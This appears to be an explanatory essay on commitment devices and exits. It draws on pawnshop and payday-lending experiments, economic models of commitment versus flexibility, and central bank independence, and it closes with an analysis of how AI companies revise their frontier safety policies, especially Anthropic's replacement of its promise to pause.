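- The flexible group received the standard contract.
- The required group had to repay in three equal monthly instalments. If they missed one, they owed a late fee of 2% of that instalment.
- The choice group could pick either contract.

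Both contracts had the same interest rate and loan size. Staff explained the terms and asked borrowers to explain them back, so confusion is unlikely to explain their choices. Only 11% of the choice group picked instalments.

| | Flexible | Required instalments | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans that ended in default | 44% | 36% | 40% |
| Average borrowing cost, in pesos | 942 | 759 | 930 |

Requiring instalments cut the default rate by 7.7 percentage points and the average borrowing cost by 183 pesos, or 19%. This cost includes interest and fees and, for borrowers who defaulted, any part of the loan they had repaid and the difference between the gold's value and the loan.

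### How much did the refusers save?

Nobody asked the required group whether they wanted instalments, so the researchers could not pick out the people who would have refused. They could still estimate the average effect on refusers by using the choice group:

1. Because the computer assigned the contracts at random, about 11% of each group should be people who would choose instalments and 89% people who would refuse them.
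2. Choosers had instalments in both the required group and the choice group. Only the refusers had different contracts in the two groups.
3. The average cost was 171 pesos lower in the required group. If the refusers account for all of that difference, they saved an average of 171 ÷ 0.89 = 192 pesos each.

The 95% confidence interval for this saving is 92 to 291 pesos, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The same calculation gives a fall in default of 4.2 percentage points among refusers, but that could be due to chance.

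Comparing the choice group with the flexible group similarly gives the effect on choosers. The estimate is a saving of 112 pesos, but there were so few choosers that the true figure could be anywhere from a loss of 900 pesos to a saving of 1,100. We therefore can't tell whether choosers gained more than refusers.

The method assumes that being offered a choice doesn't itself change how people repay, which may not be quite right. The default rate was 4 percentage points lower in the choice group than in the flexible group. If the choosers account for all of this difference, instalments must have cut their default rate by about 37 points, which seems a lot for such a small fee. The difference may be due to chance, or hearing about instalments may have prompted some refusers to repay. If it did, the method understates how much the requirement reduced default among refusers.

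Unfinished loans are another source of uncertainty. When the data ended, 13% of loans were still open, and the researchers counted them as not in default in the main results. They also tested the assumption least favourable to the requirement, that every open loan in the required group ended in default and every one in the flexible group was repaid. Under that assumption, the requirement no longer reduces default, but it still saves borrowers an average of 167 pesos.

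An average saving does not mean that everyone gained. Without further assumptions, the data show only that at least 28% of all borrowers saved money. DiTraglia and colleagues also used survey answers to predict savings for different types of borrower. Only about 1% of refusers belonged to a type predicted to pay more, although individuals within a type may have fared differently.

### Why instalments saved money

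Among borrowers who made payments, those with the flexible contract waited 83 days on average before their first payment. Those with required instalments started about 12 days sooner, and many paid close to the monthly deadlines. Their loans also ended about 23 days sooner, which reduced the interest. About half of the total saving came from fewer people losing their jewellery.

Instalments may also have helped some people who lost their jewellery anyway. In the flexible group, 12% of borrowers paid something towards the loan and then defaulted, so they lost that money too. Requiring instalments cut this share by 6.7 percentage points. DiTraglia and colleagues suggest that the deadlines made people decide earlier whether they could afford to get their jewellery back, and that those who could not afford it stopped wasting money on payments.

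The late fee seems to have been essential, even though it was only about the cost of a trip to the branch. In another part of the experiment, borrowers signed a promise to make the same monthly payments but paid no fee if they broke it. This soft commitment had no detectable effect, whether borrowers chose it or the researchers required it. The required promise saved an estimated 18 pesos, but the true effect could be anything from a saving of 142 pesos to a loss of 106.

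It is unclear why such a small fee had such a large effect. Borrowers may have felt ashamed of a formal penalty, or treated the contract as an instruction from the lender. The fee may also have made them keep better track of the dates.

### Why borrowers refused

Before borrowing, people estimated on average that they had a 92% chance of getting their jewellery back, and 72% said they were certain they would. Yet 44% of loans under the flexible contract ended in default. Few borrowers were probably using the pawnshop to sell their gold, because nearby shops would have paid its full value.

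Someone who is sure they will repay has no reason to accept deadlines, so overconfidence could explain both the refusals and the savings. Required instalments saved refusers who had felt certain they would repay an average of 216 pesos, compared with 46 pesos for other refusers. But this difference could be due to chance, and people who felt certain were no more likely than others to refuse instalments.

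Overconfident borrowers may also have responded more strongly to the late fee, because the lender could collect it only from people who came back for their jewellery. A borrower who feels certain of coming back expects to pay a 20-peso fee, but one who sees a 50% chance of coming back expects to pay 10 pesos on average.

The researchers found no sign that present bias explained the savings. But they measured it with a few hypothetical questions about money, which may have missed many present-biased people. Naivety about present bias could also be one cause of the overconfidence.

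Some borrowers may have had good reasons to refuse. Paying early is costly for someone short of cash, and the average saving falls from 183 to 107 pesos assuming they had to borrow at 7% a month to do it. Impatience can't plausibly explain most refusals, since borrowers would have to discount the future at more than 1,000% a year. But the calculations leave out the stress of meeting deadlines, and they may understate the value of flexibility. Lower costs therefore don't prove that the refusers were better off.

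### Payday borrowers who wanted a push

*Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?* (Allcott, Kim and colleagues, 2020) found a very different pattern among 1,205 payday borrowers in Indiana. A payday loan is a small loan, usually due on the borrower's next payday, that typically costs $15 per $100 borrowed for two weeks. Many people borrow again soon after repaying, which critics describe as a debt trap.

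On average, these borrowers predicted a 70% chance of taking out another payday loan within eight weeks, and 74% of those who received no reward did so. People who had taken out three or fewer loans in the previous six months underestimated their chance by 20 percentage points, while more experienced borrowers were about right.

The researchers offered some borrowers $100 if they took out no payday loans for eight weeks. They also asked these borrowers what guaranteed payment they would value as much as this offer. The average answer was $52.

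Allcott and colleagues tested whether borrowers wanted help with self-control by working out what a $100 reward for avoiding payday loans would be worth to someone who didn't need that help. Borrowers expected the reward to raise their chance of avoiding the loans from 30% to 50%, and a 50% chance of $100 is worth $50. But in the extra 20% of cases, they would give up a loan they would otherwise have taken. That loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost $100, so it averages about $50, and subtracting 20% of that leaves a value of $40. Borrowers valued the offer at $12 more than this, even though they disliked risk on average, so they seem to have wanted the extra pressure not to borrow.

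The reward reduced borrowing by 3.8 percentage points, much less than the 20 they expected. Some people may have forgotten about it, since winners claimed only 44% of the $100 gift cards.

Allcott and colleagues then used a model based on these results to compare regulations. In the model, banning payday loans made borrowers worse off, because the loans met a need and most borrowers predicted fairly accurately how long they would take to repay. A limit on repeat borrowing sometimes helped borrowers by getting them to repay sooner, but it did harm in versions of the model where the difficulty of repaying varied a lot from one payday to the next. The researchers did not test any of these regulations in practice, and the model takes people's initial need for money as given.

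The two studies are compatible. A ban takes the loan away, whereas the pawnshop rule only changed when people had to repay. The borrowers also differed in how well they predicted their own behaviour. Payday borrowers may have learned from experience, but experience doesn't always correct expectations. In Mexico City, 87% of the borrowers surveyed had pawned something before, yet borrowers were still far too optimistic on average.

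### Rules that come with a job or a degree

Employers and colleges also impose rules that people would not have chosen, such as deadlines. Laibson calls this private paternalism, meaning that a private organisation restricts people's freedom in a way that benefits them. Organisations have little reason to advertise these rules, because people who expect to work hard anyway see them only as a loss of freedom.

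Laibson's model explains why such rules can survive when nobody asks for them. If pay equals effort, the worker from his earlier example, whose β is one half, exerts an effort of 0.5 when left alone. The worker earns 0.5 and the effort costs 0.125, for a net gain of 0.375. At a strict firm that requires an effort of 1, the same worker earns 1 at a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5.

A naive recruit joins the strict firm after hearing that its staff are more satisfied, without understanding why it is better. Once the work starts, the recruit would rather slack off. The rule holds only because changing jobs is hard enough to stop them from leaving straight away.

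This depends on recruits judging firms by other people's experience. If they rely on their own predictions, a firm can exploit them by promising high pay for a level of effort they won't reach.

Pawn lending looks more like this second case. The lender made 43% of the loan amount when a borrower defaulted without paying anything, but only 22.5% when a borrower repaid in full on the last day. Borrowers with required instalments were more likely to come back for another loan, but DiTraglia and colleagues estimate that requiring them would still cut the lender's profit per borrower by 12% to 19%. Lenders therefore have little reason to introduce instalments, and borrowers don't ask for them.

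According to Laibson, private rules are also likely to fail when their benefits come too late for current members to report, as with pensions, or when nobody can enforce them, as in many people's homes. He thinks there may be a case for government rules in these areas, such as compulsory saving for retirement. But he does not measure how much workers or students gain from the rules they already face, and employers have their own reasons for wanting people to work harder.

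### What would justify a mandate?

Low take-up alone does not justify making a device compulsory, since people may have good reasons to refuse it. Unless a rule mainly protects others, as safety laws for AI labs do, we need evidence that it helps the people who would refuse it. The pawnshop experiment supports requiring monthly instalments with a small late fee on similar loans, because borrowers who would have refused these terms saved far more than the 32 pesos that borrowers paid in fees on average.

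The pawnshop evidence does not support requiring contracts with heavy penalties. Pawnshop borrowers who defaulted never had to pay the late fee, whereas a deposit contract takes money from the people who fail. More than half of the savers who accepted John's instalment account had to pay the penalty. Making everyone sign such a contract could impose the same loss on people who were right to refuse it.

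A law requiring instalments from everyone might also have side effects that the experiment could not detect. The lender in the experiment kept its interest rate and loan sizes the same, but lenders subject to the law might charge more or lend less to make up for the lost profit.

People who keep borrowing may understand what they are doing better than experts assume. Before releasing their results, Allcott and colleagues surveyed 103 people with expertise in payday lending or behavioural economics, and 56% thought a ban would be good for borrowers. On average, these experts guessed that borrowers would put their chance of borrowing again at 40%, but borrowers put it at 70%.

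## When should a commitment have an exit, and who should control it?

Someone who wants to abandon a commitment may be giving in to temptation, or may have learned something since making it. An exit lets people leave for either reason, so whether it is worth having depends on how often each occurs and whether anyone can tell them apart.

### The runner's dilemma

Bryan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a runner called Rachel. Before a 10-mile training session, she signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks instead of running. She believes the run is worth the pain, but expects to change her mind once she is on the road.

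Suppose Rachel values the benefits of the run at $100 and expects the pain to be as bad as losing $60. Halfway round, it feels as bad as losing $150. She wants to walk, but the penalty keeps her running. If tiredness is making her exaggerate and the pain is really only as bad as losing $60, the run leaves her $40 better off, but if it really is as bad as losing $150, the run leaves her $50 worse off.

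Economists who study present bias usually side with the earlier self. But the later Rachel can feel how much the run hurts, while the earlier Rachel relies on memory, and people may remember pain as milder than it was. Her choices can't show which self is right, because either way she signs the contract and later wants to get out of it.

Economists have proposed two ways of judging such contracts. Gul and Pesendorfer treat each choice as right for the circumstances it was made in. Rachel chose to sign, so on this view the contract makes her better off. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that one of the choices may be a mistake, but identifying the mistake takes more information than economists normally use. Bryan and colleagues don't choose between these approaches, though they favour adding psychological evidence to data on choices.

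### Commitment against flexibility

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked how much freedom people should leave themselves if they expect both temptation and new information. In their model, a person divides a sum of money between spending now, c, and saving for later, k. A shock, θ, determines how much they need to spend now. Before the shock, they want their later choice to maximise

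θU(c) + W(k)

where U and W are the satisfaction from spending now and later. When the time comes, they maximise

θU(c) + βW(k)

The shock is real, and the person should respond to it. But present bias (β) also makes them want to spend more than they planned, whatever the shock.

As in Laibson's model, only the person can observe the shock, so a contract can't make exceptions for genuine need. In advance, the person can only choose which combinations of spending and saving will remain available.

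Suppose someone has $300, and each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. This month is equally likely to be ordinary (θ = 0.5) or expensive (θ = 1.5). Looking ahead, they want to spend $100 in an ordinary month and $180 in an expensive one. The best arrangement depends on their β:

| β | Spending if left free: ordinary month | Spending if left free: expensive month | Best options to leave open |
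|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $125 | $205 | $100 or $180 |
| 0.5 | $150 | $225 | $112.50 or $187.50 |
| 0.3 | $187.50 | $250 | $150 only |

With a β of 0.7, the person can get exactly what they planned by ruling out every spending level except $100 and $180. In an ordinary month they would like to spend $125, but $180 is so far above that level that they choose $100.

With a β of 0.5, the person would choose $180 even in an ordinary month. To prevent this, the arrangement has to make the lower option more attractive by raising it to $112.50, and the higher option rises to $187.50. The person now spends more than they planned in both cases, but can still spend more in an expensive month than in an ordinary one.

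With a β of 0.3, they want to spend $187.50 in an ordinary month, which is more than even an expensive month calls for. Keeping two options would allow so much spending that a fixed $150 is better. In the two-shock model, flexibility stops being worthwhile once β falls to the ratio of the smaller shock to the larger, here one third. An exit is therefore most useful when real emergencies are much more pressing than everyday temptations.

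### When is a minimum enough?

Amador and colleagues then allow for a continuous range of shocks. If the size of the shocks is limited, the best arrangement always includes a minimum amount of saving. Some people will want to spend more than even the largest shock could justify, so a minimum that stops only this excess does no harm. The best minimum is a little stricter and also stops some spending that a large shock could justify.

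The minimum starts to bind at a cut-off shock, θ*, which is normally given by

θ* = β × (the average of all shocks above θ*)

In the $300 example, suppose the shock is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. With a β of 0.7, the cut-off is about 0.81 and the person should have to save at least $139. They can save more, but the minimum binds about 69% of the time. With a β of 0.9, the minimum falls to $127 and binds only 27% of the time.

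A minimum is the only restriction needed if larger shocks do not become rare too quickly. If f(θ) is the probability density of a shock, the condition is

θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

for every shock below the cut-off. With a β of 0.7, this means that a shock 1% larger can be at most about 4.3% less likely. Many common distributions meet this condition, and it is easier to meet when present bias is mild. If it fails, the person can do better by also ruling out some of the choices above the minimum.

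The best policy also depends on how large shocks can be. For one distribution with no upper limit, Amador and colleagues find that complete freedom is best if very large shocks are common enough. This fits the result from Laibson's model that a fixed deadline is worth less when costs are more uncertain.

A person could set their own minimum by putting part of their money in a locked account and leaving the rest accessible. Real accounts often allow early withdrawals for a fee. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Commitment-Flexibility Trade-Off and Withdrawal Penalties*, use the same model to show that such fees can be part of the best contract, even though people with genuine emergencies have to pay them too. They also cite evidence that urgent needs for cash are a major reason people withdraw early.

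### Breaking promises without weakness of will

Governments can have trouble keeping to a plan even without present bias. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best available policy at every moment than by following a fixed rule, because people base their decisions on what they expect the government to do later.

One of their examples is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build. If the government could credibly refuse to build dams and levees there, people would stay away. But once there are houses, the best policy is to protect them, and people build because they know this. Patents raise a similar problem. Once someone has invented a product, the public would gain from letting anyone copy it, but a government that allowed this would discourage future inventors.

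Their best-known example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose normal unemployment is 5%, and each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point. Suppose also the harm to society is the square of the inflation rate plus eight times the unemployment rate.

1. The government promises zero inflation. If people believe it and it keeps its word, the cost is 0 + 8 × 5 = 40.
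2. Once people have agreed wages on this basis, the government can do better by creating 2% inflation. Unemployment falls to 4%, and the cost is 4 + 8 × 4 = 36.
3. People see this coming and expect 2% inflation. Unemployment stays at 5%, so the cost is 4 + 8 × 5 = 44.
4. If the government now returned to zero inflation, unemployment would rise to 6% and the cost to 48. So it keeps inflation at 2%.

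The government ends up with a cost of 44 instead of 40, even though it made the best choice at each step. Kydland and Prescott stress that the problem is not short-sightedness, and that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil". Unlike a present-biased saver, who needs protection from a later self with different wants, this government wants the same thing throughout but needs other people to believe its promise.

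*Monetary Policy without Commitment*, a more recent paper by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, also finds in its model that society is much worse off when a central bank cannot commit than when it keeps to an inflation target.

### Delegating to someone stricter

A government can delegate the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that society can gain from this. If the banker in the example puts four times as much weight on the square of inflation, they will choose 0.5% inflation instead of 2%. People will expect this, so unemployment will still be 5%.

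But the banker also responds too little to unexpected events, such as a jump in oil prices that threatens jobs. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal banker should put a large but finite extra weight on inflation.

In a 1992 article, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann proposed that a government appoint a strict central banker but keep the power to dismiss or overrule them if it accepts a penalty. Economists often call this exit an escape clause, although it carries a penalty for leaving and does not list the permitted reasons.

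Suppose that overruling the banker would leave the government 10 points worse off, through lost trust and political trouble. In a mild recession, the banker's policy is 6 points worse for the government than the one the government wants, so the government doesn't intervene. In a severe recession, the banker's preferred policy would be 25 points worse. The banker knows the government would overrule it, so the banker relaxes the policy until it is only 10 points worse. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann, 2003) explains that the banker gives way just enough that the government never has to overrule them.

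The banker's independence therefore depends on how much the government would lose by using the exit. If it would lose almost nothing, the banker has to do almost everything the government wants. If it would lose an extremely large amount, the government has no protection from a banker who is too strict in a crisis. The model also implies that a central bank may be under political influence even if no government has ever overruled it.

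An exit can also help cause the crisis it was meant for. Suppose a country has fixed its exchange rate but can abandon the rate in an emergency. If investors expect it to do so, they will demand higher interest rates or move their money abroad. That makes the fixed rate harder to keep, and the government may have to abandon a rate it could otherwise have maintained.

### Do independent central banks keep inflation down?

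Among rich countries, those whose laws gave the central bank more independence have tended to have lower inflation. But in 1992, the economist Alex Cukierman found no such relationship when he included poorer countries.

Even in rich countries, central bank independence may not be the cause of low inflation. Voters who strongly dislike inflation may elect governments that keep it low, and may also support an independent central bank. Countries with independent banks would then have lower inflation even if independence made no difference. The law is also an imperfect measure of independence, because a government may pressure a bank that is independent on paper.

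Carola Binder (2018) measured this pressure more directly, using written accounts of what governments did. On average, about 10% of central banks faced political pressure, and those that did tended to have higher and more persistent inflation. This correlation doesn't show that pressure causes inflation, since governments may put more pressure on central banks when inflation is already high and interest rates are rising.

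A central bank has little protection when a president can easily replace its governor, as Turkey's recent experience shows. In March 2021, President Erdoğan dismissed the central bank's governor two days after a large rise in interest rates. The bank began cutting rates that September despite high inflation, and annual inflation passed 80% in 2022. The rate cuts were not the only cause, because energy prices also pushed up inflation around the world that year.

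### Who is being bound?

If Elster is right that constitutions mostly bind people other than those who write them, then constitutions are weak evidence that groups can bind themselves. For example, a party that expects to lose the next election may support limits on government power because those limits would soon apply to its rivals.

Amador and colleagues also apply their model to public spending. A government learns how much the public needs its services, but it also values spending more than citizens do. Under the same condition as before, the best constitution sets an upper limit on spending. The mathematics is the same as for the saver, but here citizens bind the government. Halac and Yared extend this approach to governments with a present bias of their own, and note that no fiscal constitution can specify what to do in every situation.

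In an example from Kydland and Prescott, workers who control the government might adopt a constitution that stops them from seizing the wealth of the rich. The rich would then save and invest more, which would raise wages. The workers limit their own power in order to change how other people behave. Because that purpose is strategic, the constitution is not a commitment device under Bryan and colleagues' definition. The same is true of an independent central bank if its purpose is to convince workers and firms that inflation will stay low.

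### Who enforces the commitment?

A saver can rely on a bank to keep an account locked, and courts can enforce the contract. But a government that creates an independent central bank by law can usually pass another law to abolish it. Adding a second body to oversee the first doesn't solve this problem, because someone then has to oversee the second.

Lohmann argues that a government's commitment holds if enough people would notice a breach and punish the government for it. Voters may remove it from office, unions may demand higher wages, and investors may move their money elsewhere. She compares this to the difference between discussing marriage over dinner and exchanging vows in front of relatives. The vows are harder to deny later, and a couple who breaks them will have to face the guests.

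Different audiences are good at enforcing different commitments. Voters can inflict the heaviest punishment, but most do not follow the details of monetary policy. They would notice if the government dismissed the central banker or devalued the currency, but might not recognise a good reason for doing so. Lohmann gives the example of France, which had tied the franc to the German mark. After reunification, the German central bank set policy to suit Germany, which may have given France good reason to break the link. But the French government could still expect voters to punish it for doing so, because they were unlikely to follow the argument.

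Specialists are better at telling a good excuse from a bad one, but there are usually too few of them to threaten a government. From 1973, the German central bank announced targets for money supply growth. It regularly missed them, but it explained why to the economists, banks and unions who followed its work, and its reputation did not suffer.

Regional governments also protected the German bank. They paid little attention to inflation, but they appointed most of the bank's governing council, wanted to keep that power, and could use the upper house of parliament to resist changes to the bank. When the federal government reformed the bank in 1957 and 1992, it got most of what it wanted, but only after delays and political damage.

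Lohmann supports her theory with historical examples rather than a statistical test, and the theory can be hard to disprove. For instance, she suggests that countries often break the conditions of International Monetary Fund loans because nobody with enough power cares, but also that some of these breaches may be a sign of healthy flexibility. To tell which explanation fits a given breach, we would need to know in advance which breaches the audience ought to excuse.

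### What makes an exit safe?

Written exit conditions work best when an outsider can check them. The Green Bank, for example, required proof before it allowed early withdrawals from locked accounts. Vague conditions give less protection. American law allows a president to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve "for cause" but does not define the phrase. In August 2025, President Trump announced that he was dismissing Governor Lisa Cook over alleged mortgage fraud. She denied the allegation and challenged the dismissal in court. A list of specific grounds would leave less room for such disputes, but it could omit emergencies that nobody foresaw.

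A price can deal with some of these unforeseen cases, because people can decide whether an emergency is serious enough to justify paying. The price should be worth paying in a real emergency but not for an ordinary temptation. As the $300 example shows, this is difficult when temptation is as strong as a real need. Someone with present bias should also have to pay immediately, because they will give less weight to a later penalty. A price that is high enough today may become too low if the gains from breaking the commitment grow.

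Another safeguard is to let someone else decide whether the conditions have been met. That person should not gain from the exit, and the people bound by the commitment should not be able to replace them easily. The trusts and boards set over some AI labs are attempts at this. But someone who gains nothing from an exit may also lose nothing by refusing it, so they may refuse too often. Rogoff's central banker has this fault when a shock threatens jobs. It helps if the decision-maker also loses something when they refuse wrongly. Lohmann's central banker, for example, risks dismissal.

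Delay protects against temptations that pass, which is why Schelling wanted people to give notice before a relapse. Kydland and Prescott suggested a two-year delay before changes to economic rules take effect, but for a different reason. A government gains from unexpected inflation only if people have already agreed wages and prices. If it has to announce the change two years ahead, most people can adjust first, so the government gains little.

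A delay before exit is less useful against a temptation that lasts, and it can be disastrous in an emergency that needs a quick response. Kydland and Prescott therefore wanted rules to be slow to change "in all but emergency situations". But an emergency exception gives anyone who wants to avoid the delay a reason to declare an emergency, so an independent decision-maker matters most when the exit is fast.

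## What became of AI labs' revisable safety policies?

AI companies can mostly release themselves from the safety policies they publish. A frontier safety policy sets out which dangerous abilities a developer of the most capable ("frontier") AI models will test for, and which safeguards it will have in place before it trains or releases a model with those abilities. Most of the rules are if-then rules. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must first find ways to block such requests and to stop anyone from stealing the model.

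Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each company can revise its own policy.

The policies only partly fit the strict definition of a commitment device. When Anthropic (2026) explained a major rewrite of its policy, it listed its original aims. One was to create an "internal forcing function" that would make staff treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, which is a way for a company to hold itself to a plan. But Anthropic also had strategic aims. It hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to act.

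### Who can change the policies?

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Google published the second and third versions of its safety framework in February and September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can amend it | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse decisions | Google, through its own governance bodies |
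| Notice of a change | Publication on or before the day it takes effect | No set period | No set period |
| Cost of a breach | Internal investigation; the board hears of serious cases, and the public may | Internal investigation and corrective action | No set penalty |
| Main exits | Amendment; roadmap goals are not binding | Amendment; leadership can accept remaining risks | Amendment |
| Clause on competitors | Must delay only with good evidence that it has a clear lead or that its rivals are safe | May lower safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures (February 2025 version) |

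The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board. The board has to consult the trust about changes to the safety policy but doesn't need its consent. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a deputy makes the final decisions and appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group. Leadership can act without waiting for the group's advice.

None of the companies has to give the public time to object. Anthropic can publish a new version on the day it takes effect, whereas Kydland and Prescott wanted a two-year delay before changes to economic rules took effect. The companies also set no fines for themselves. Some laws now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but the companies meet these requirements with separate documents. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, but names another document, the *Frontier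 Governance Framework*, as its framework under California law.

The clauses on competitors differ in what happens when nobody knows how safe a rival is. OpenAI starts out bound. It can lower its safeguards only after it has "rigorously" confirmed that another developer has built or released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. It must then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
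- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks. OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group assesses whether safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release, it considers, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose.

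Anthropic may continue by default, but it must delay in two situations. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match its most capable models, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It must also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. If the evidence is unclear, OpenAI's safeguards stay in place, but Anthropic has no duty to delay.

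### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. The first version grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with higher levels for more capable models. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels".

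Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version of its policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, a footnote also allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

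Anthropic (2026) lists several small breaches from the policy's first year on its page of policy updates. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six because it thought the shorter interval led to rushed work.

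The third safety level was probably the most expensive requirement to take effect. Anthropic activated it for some of its models in May 2025, adding stronger security and automated filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company says that the policy led it to develop better filters and that the cost was reasonable.

However, Anthropic had relaxed two related terms shortly before. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not develop in distinct levels. In May, it narrowed the security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level was misuse by large numbers of people.

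### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

The promise to pause lasted 29 months, and there is no publicly known case in which it forced Anthropic to stop. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds were harder to apply than expected. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But these tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.
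- Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

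Anthropic added that one careful company could make the world less safe by pausing, because the least careful developers would then set the pace of development and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Whether a pause would backfire depends on how much it changes other developers' behaviour. Suppose four developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is about 3.9%. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 3.0%. If the others become less careful in its absence and their risk rises to 1.5% each, the total rises to about 4.4%. In this example, the pause increases the total risk only if each remaining developer's risk rises by more than about a third. Anthropic did not publish an estimate of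 this effect.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most for AI that can greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers with such systems be required to make a strong argument that even malicious employees, up to the chief executive, could not use them to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan includes ambitious security research, detailed records of AI development, and AI tools that search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic will try to follow the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

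### What the new policy added

Anthropic also took on new duties. It now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the dangers from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. If its argument relies heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks, both the board and the Trust have to approve the report. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it can revise but will publicly grade itself against.

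Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that can dramatically speed up AI research and the public version leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers must see almost the whole report, can publish their disagreements, and cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic.

Anthropic kept an officer responsible for the policy and a process for staff to report breaches anonymously. It also commissions an outside review about once a year, though the reviewers check only whether the company followed its procedures.

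It then amended the policy four times in less than five months:

- Version 3.1 (April 2026) clarified the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and confirmed that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it.
- Version 3.2 (April) gave the Trust the power to request an external review and to approve the choice of reviewers.
- Version 3.3 (May) revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model now has to substitute for scarce, world-leading experts, rather than just help a team significantly. However, the threshold now covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, whereas the old one covered only far worse ones.
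- Version 3.4 (July) required Anthropic to disclose when it removes information from a public report. But the complete report now has to go to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

Version 3.4 also narrowed the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is no longer met if AI tools double the pace of progress but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic made this change because it wanted to identify the point at which progress starts to accelerate rapidly.

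### Was the change justified?

The main argument for version 3.0 is that Anthropic was honest about a promise it might have been unable to keep. It could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. The new reports also explain risks in more detail than the old policy required.

Staying at the frontier may also give a company more influence. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that good practices attract talented staff, which pushes rivals to adopt the same practices, and that this works best when the company is in the lead. He acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, which gives his argument some support. But rivals that copy a company's strict rules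 may also copy its decision to relax them.

The main argument against the change is that a promise to pause matters most during a race, and Anthropic removed it because of a possible race. If every developer waits for the others to become safe before pausing, none of them has to pause. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a clear lead and whether its rivals' safeguards are good enough.

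The timing also invites suspicion. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automated AI research. Reaching it would have triggered further duties under the old policy. Counting the two changes in 2025, version 3.0 was the third time Anthropic relaxed a term as it was about to matter more. We would expect this pattern from a company giving in to temptation, but also from one that learns whether a rule is workable only when it has to apply it.

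The three reasons Anthropic gave are not equally good evidence that it learned from experience. It seems to have discovered that its tests were ambiguous by using them. But it says it already knew in 2023 that one company probably couldn't put some of the highest safeguards in place alone, and that it hoped governments would help by the time those safeguards were needed. When governments didn't help, Anthropic changed the promise.

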